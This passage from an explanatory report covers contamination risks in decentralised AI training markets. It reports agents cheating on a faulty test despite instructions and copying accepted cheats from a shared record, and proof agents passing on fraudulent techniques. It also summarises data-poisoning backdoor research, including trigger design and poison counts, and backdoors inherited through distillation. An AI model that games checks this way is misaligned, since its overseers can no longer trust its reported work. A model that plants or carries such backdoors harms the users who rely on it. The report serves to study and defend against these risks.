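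Using different models as teacher and student gave much less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own text, preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and transfer was not consistently stronger in same-model pairs. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include the trait directly. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, even if the word never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

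These results matter for subnets such as 97 and 120, where competitors build on the published winner. If the winner has an odd trait, most of its rivals will soon have it too, so the trainer can't dilute it by pooling their answers. A student that starts from the same open model is the most exposed. The trainer could start the student from another family and train it only on text, but that gives up some of the useful transfer, as the letter-counting experiment shows. The protection is also incomplete, since preferences crossed model families through filtered prose in two studies that Tang and colleagues cite.

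Inspecting the data is a poor way to find such traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where the data came from and testing the generator. Testing is practical when operators publish their models, and at least possible when a trainer can query an unpublished one. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes such data would cause in training correlate with the direction of the teacher's trait inside the model. A trainer might use this to screen data for a known trait, but nobody has a reliable way to find a trait the trainer hasn't thought of.

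### Planted behaviour

Some contamination is deliberate. An attacker can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included poisoned documents meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.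 In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and a more complicated one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, though in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

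The main lesson for a market is to limit the number of examples from each operator as well as their share of the training set. A 1% limit on a training set of 200,000 examples would still let one operator supply 2,000. Even without duplicate identities, each of 256 generators contributing equally would supply about 780. A trainer with that many generators can set a much lower limit.

A student may inherit a teacher's backdoor, depending on whether it learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a trigger, then distilled them using data without examples of the backdoor. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students that matched the teachers' full probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. Text therefore seems much safer than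 probabilities here, although the same text did pass on knowledge of a test. One likely reason for the difference is that training on a test changes a teacher's answers a little almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

Text is less safe if some of the prompts contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 training prompts and measured how much more often a model refused after the trigger than after six similar but harmless strings. The results below are for triggers at the end of the prompt.

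| Student | Distilled from a backdoored teacher | Same prompts, no teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples and hardly needed the teacher. The Qwen student did need it, and reached 0.40 by training on the teacher's text alone. The students without a teacher had trained on the same fixed refusal for the triggered prompts, but on human answers for the clean ones. The difference must therefore have come from the 2,850 clean answers, perhaps because text from a related model is easier to fit and leaves a small student more capacity for the unusual examples.

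Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and training a comparison student without the teacher. These tests work only when a particular trigger is suspected. To guard against unknown triggers, a trainer can write the prompts instead of accepting them from operators, remove responses that don't fit their prompts (such as unexplained refusals), and finish training on data from a trusted source. The trainer can also record which operator supplied each example, then retrain without a suspected operator's data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

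### Judges that favour their own students

A model acting as a judge tends to give higher scores to students trained on its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

To measure the bias, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the score is

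$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}.$$

The score is 20% if each student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher. With Mistral-7B students on Arena-Hard, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7%. In an otherwise even contest, that corresponds to win rates of about 64% and 36%.

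GPT-4o and Llama scored between −1.5% and 2.3%, so the bias doesn't affect every pair. But a score near zero could also mean that both judges favour the same style and overrate students that have it. The bias was worse for small students, possibly because they learn a teacher's format and phrasing more easily than its reasoning. It also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge's model.

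This bias can affect a market twice in each cycle. A judge that scores generators will give higher scores to those related to it, which increases their share of the training set. If the trainer then uses the same judge to measure the student, the student will seem to have improved more than it has. By the second cycle, some of the generators may themselves be students of the judge. A trainer should use a judge from a model family that supplied none of the training data, and compare its scores with those of a second, unrelated judge. Where a program can check the answer, the trainer can make the final measurement without a judge.

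### Cheating that counts as success

Answers that only look correct can pass a weak check, and other agents may then copy them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no honest solution could pass. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any impossible task.

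When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The team instructions were part of the cause, because they said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

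Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. The record contained working code for a problem that nobody could solve honestly, so the agents may have copied the method and ignored the verdict. Results also differed between models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

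The agents' weights never changed, so Vaid's experiments show what models do after seeing a cheat during a task, not what they learn from training on one. Most of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes. In that case, 39% cheated on the next problem, against 32% in the comparison group. Vaid calls the effect of accepted cheats in a training set an open problem, but cites earlier research in which models that learned to cheat in training also cheated on unrelated tasks.

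Cheats that a market accepts could easily end up in a training set. If 5% of agents solve a hard problem honestly and another 10% find a way past its visible tests, two thirds of the accepted trajectories are cheats. Publishing winning agents adds the exposure that Vaid measured, because every competitor can read the trick. Something similar happened among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

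Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The trainer should rerun those tests on training data before each cycle, because people often find flaws in a checker after it has accepted thousands of answers. Problems that suddenly go from almost no accepted answers to many also deserve a look, since the jump may come from a real discovery or from a trick.

### Rights to the answers and a record of their origin

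A generator on subnet 18 could resell text from GPT-4 or Claude, and a trainer who bought that text faced legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. These terms bind the customer, but it is less clear whether they bind someone who buys the answers from that customer, or when a small specialist model counts as a competitor. Either way, a provider can close the generator operator's account, which would immediately cut off that part of the market's supply.

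Providers have become more willing to act. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Such disputes can affect trainers who have never used a closed model. Distil, for example, has used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as its teacher since May. If Anthropic's accusation is right, students in that contest may have learned indirectly from Claude.

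Open models have licence conditions too. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation. Meta lets people train other models on the outputs of Llama 3.1 and later versions, but anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Anyone who trains a model on pooled answers from ten models has to meet the conditions of all ten.

Resold answers may also contain deliberate errors. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests defences that providers could use against distillation, including one that replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of correct answers with plausible wrong ones in the same style. Providers may be reluctant to do this because it would also harm paying customers. A verifier would catch most such errors in mathematics or code, but a judge might not, because the wrong answers read like the model's normal ones.

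Both the legal and the technical problems are easier to handle if every training example comes with a record of its origin.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The prompt, its author, its date and its group of reworded versions | Keeping test questions out of training |
| The operator and account that answered | Limiting each operator's examples and removing a suspect's |
| The model and version, its starting model, and how the trainer confirmed them | Counting real teachers and finding shared traits |
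| The licence or terms that applied on that date | Deciding whether the example may be used |
| The full trajectory and the sampling settings | Finding cheats and repeating the generation |
| Every check or judge, with its version and result | Rescoring when someone finds a flaw |
| Any earlier student among the model's ancestors | Finding closed loops |
| The training sets that included the example | Knowing which students to retrain |

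Apart from the trajectory, which the trainer needs anyway, such a record might take a kilobyte or two per example, so the extra fields for 200,000 examples would fit in a few hundred megabytes. The record's weak point is the model's identity, because an operator can claim to run an open model while reselling a closed one. The trainer can confirm the claim only by checking the computation, as Prime Intellect does, or by comparing the operator's mistakes with those of known models. It makes sense to mark unconfirmed examples and keep them in a separate part of the training set. If a problem appears later, deleting the examples won't remove what the student has already learned from them, so the trainer will have to go back to an earlier student and retrain without them.
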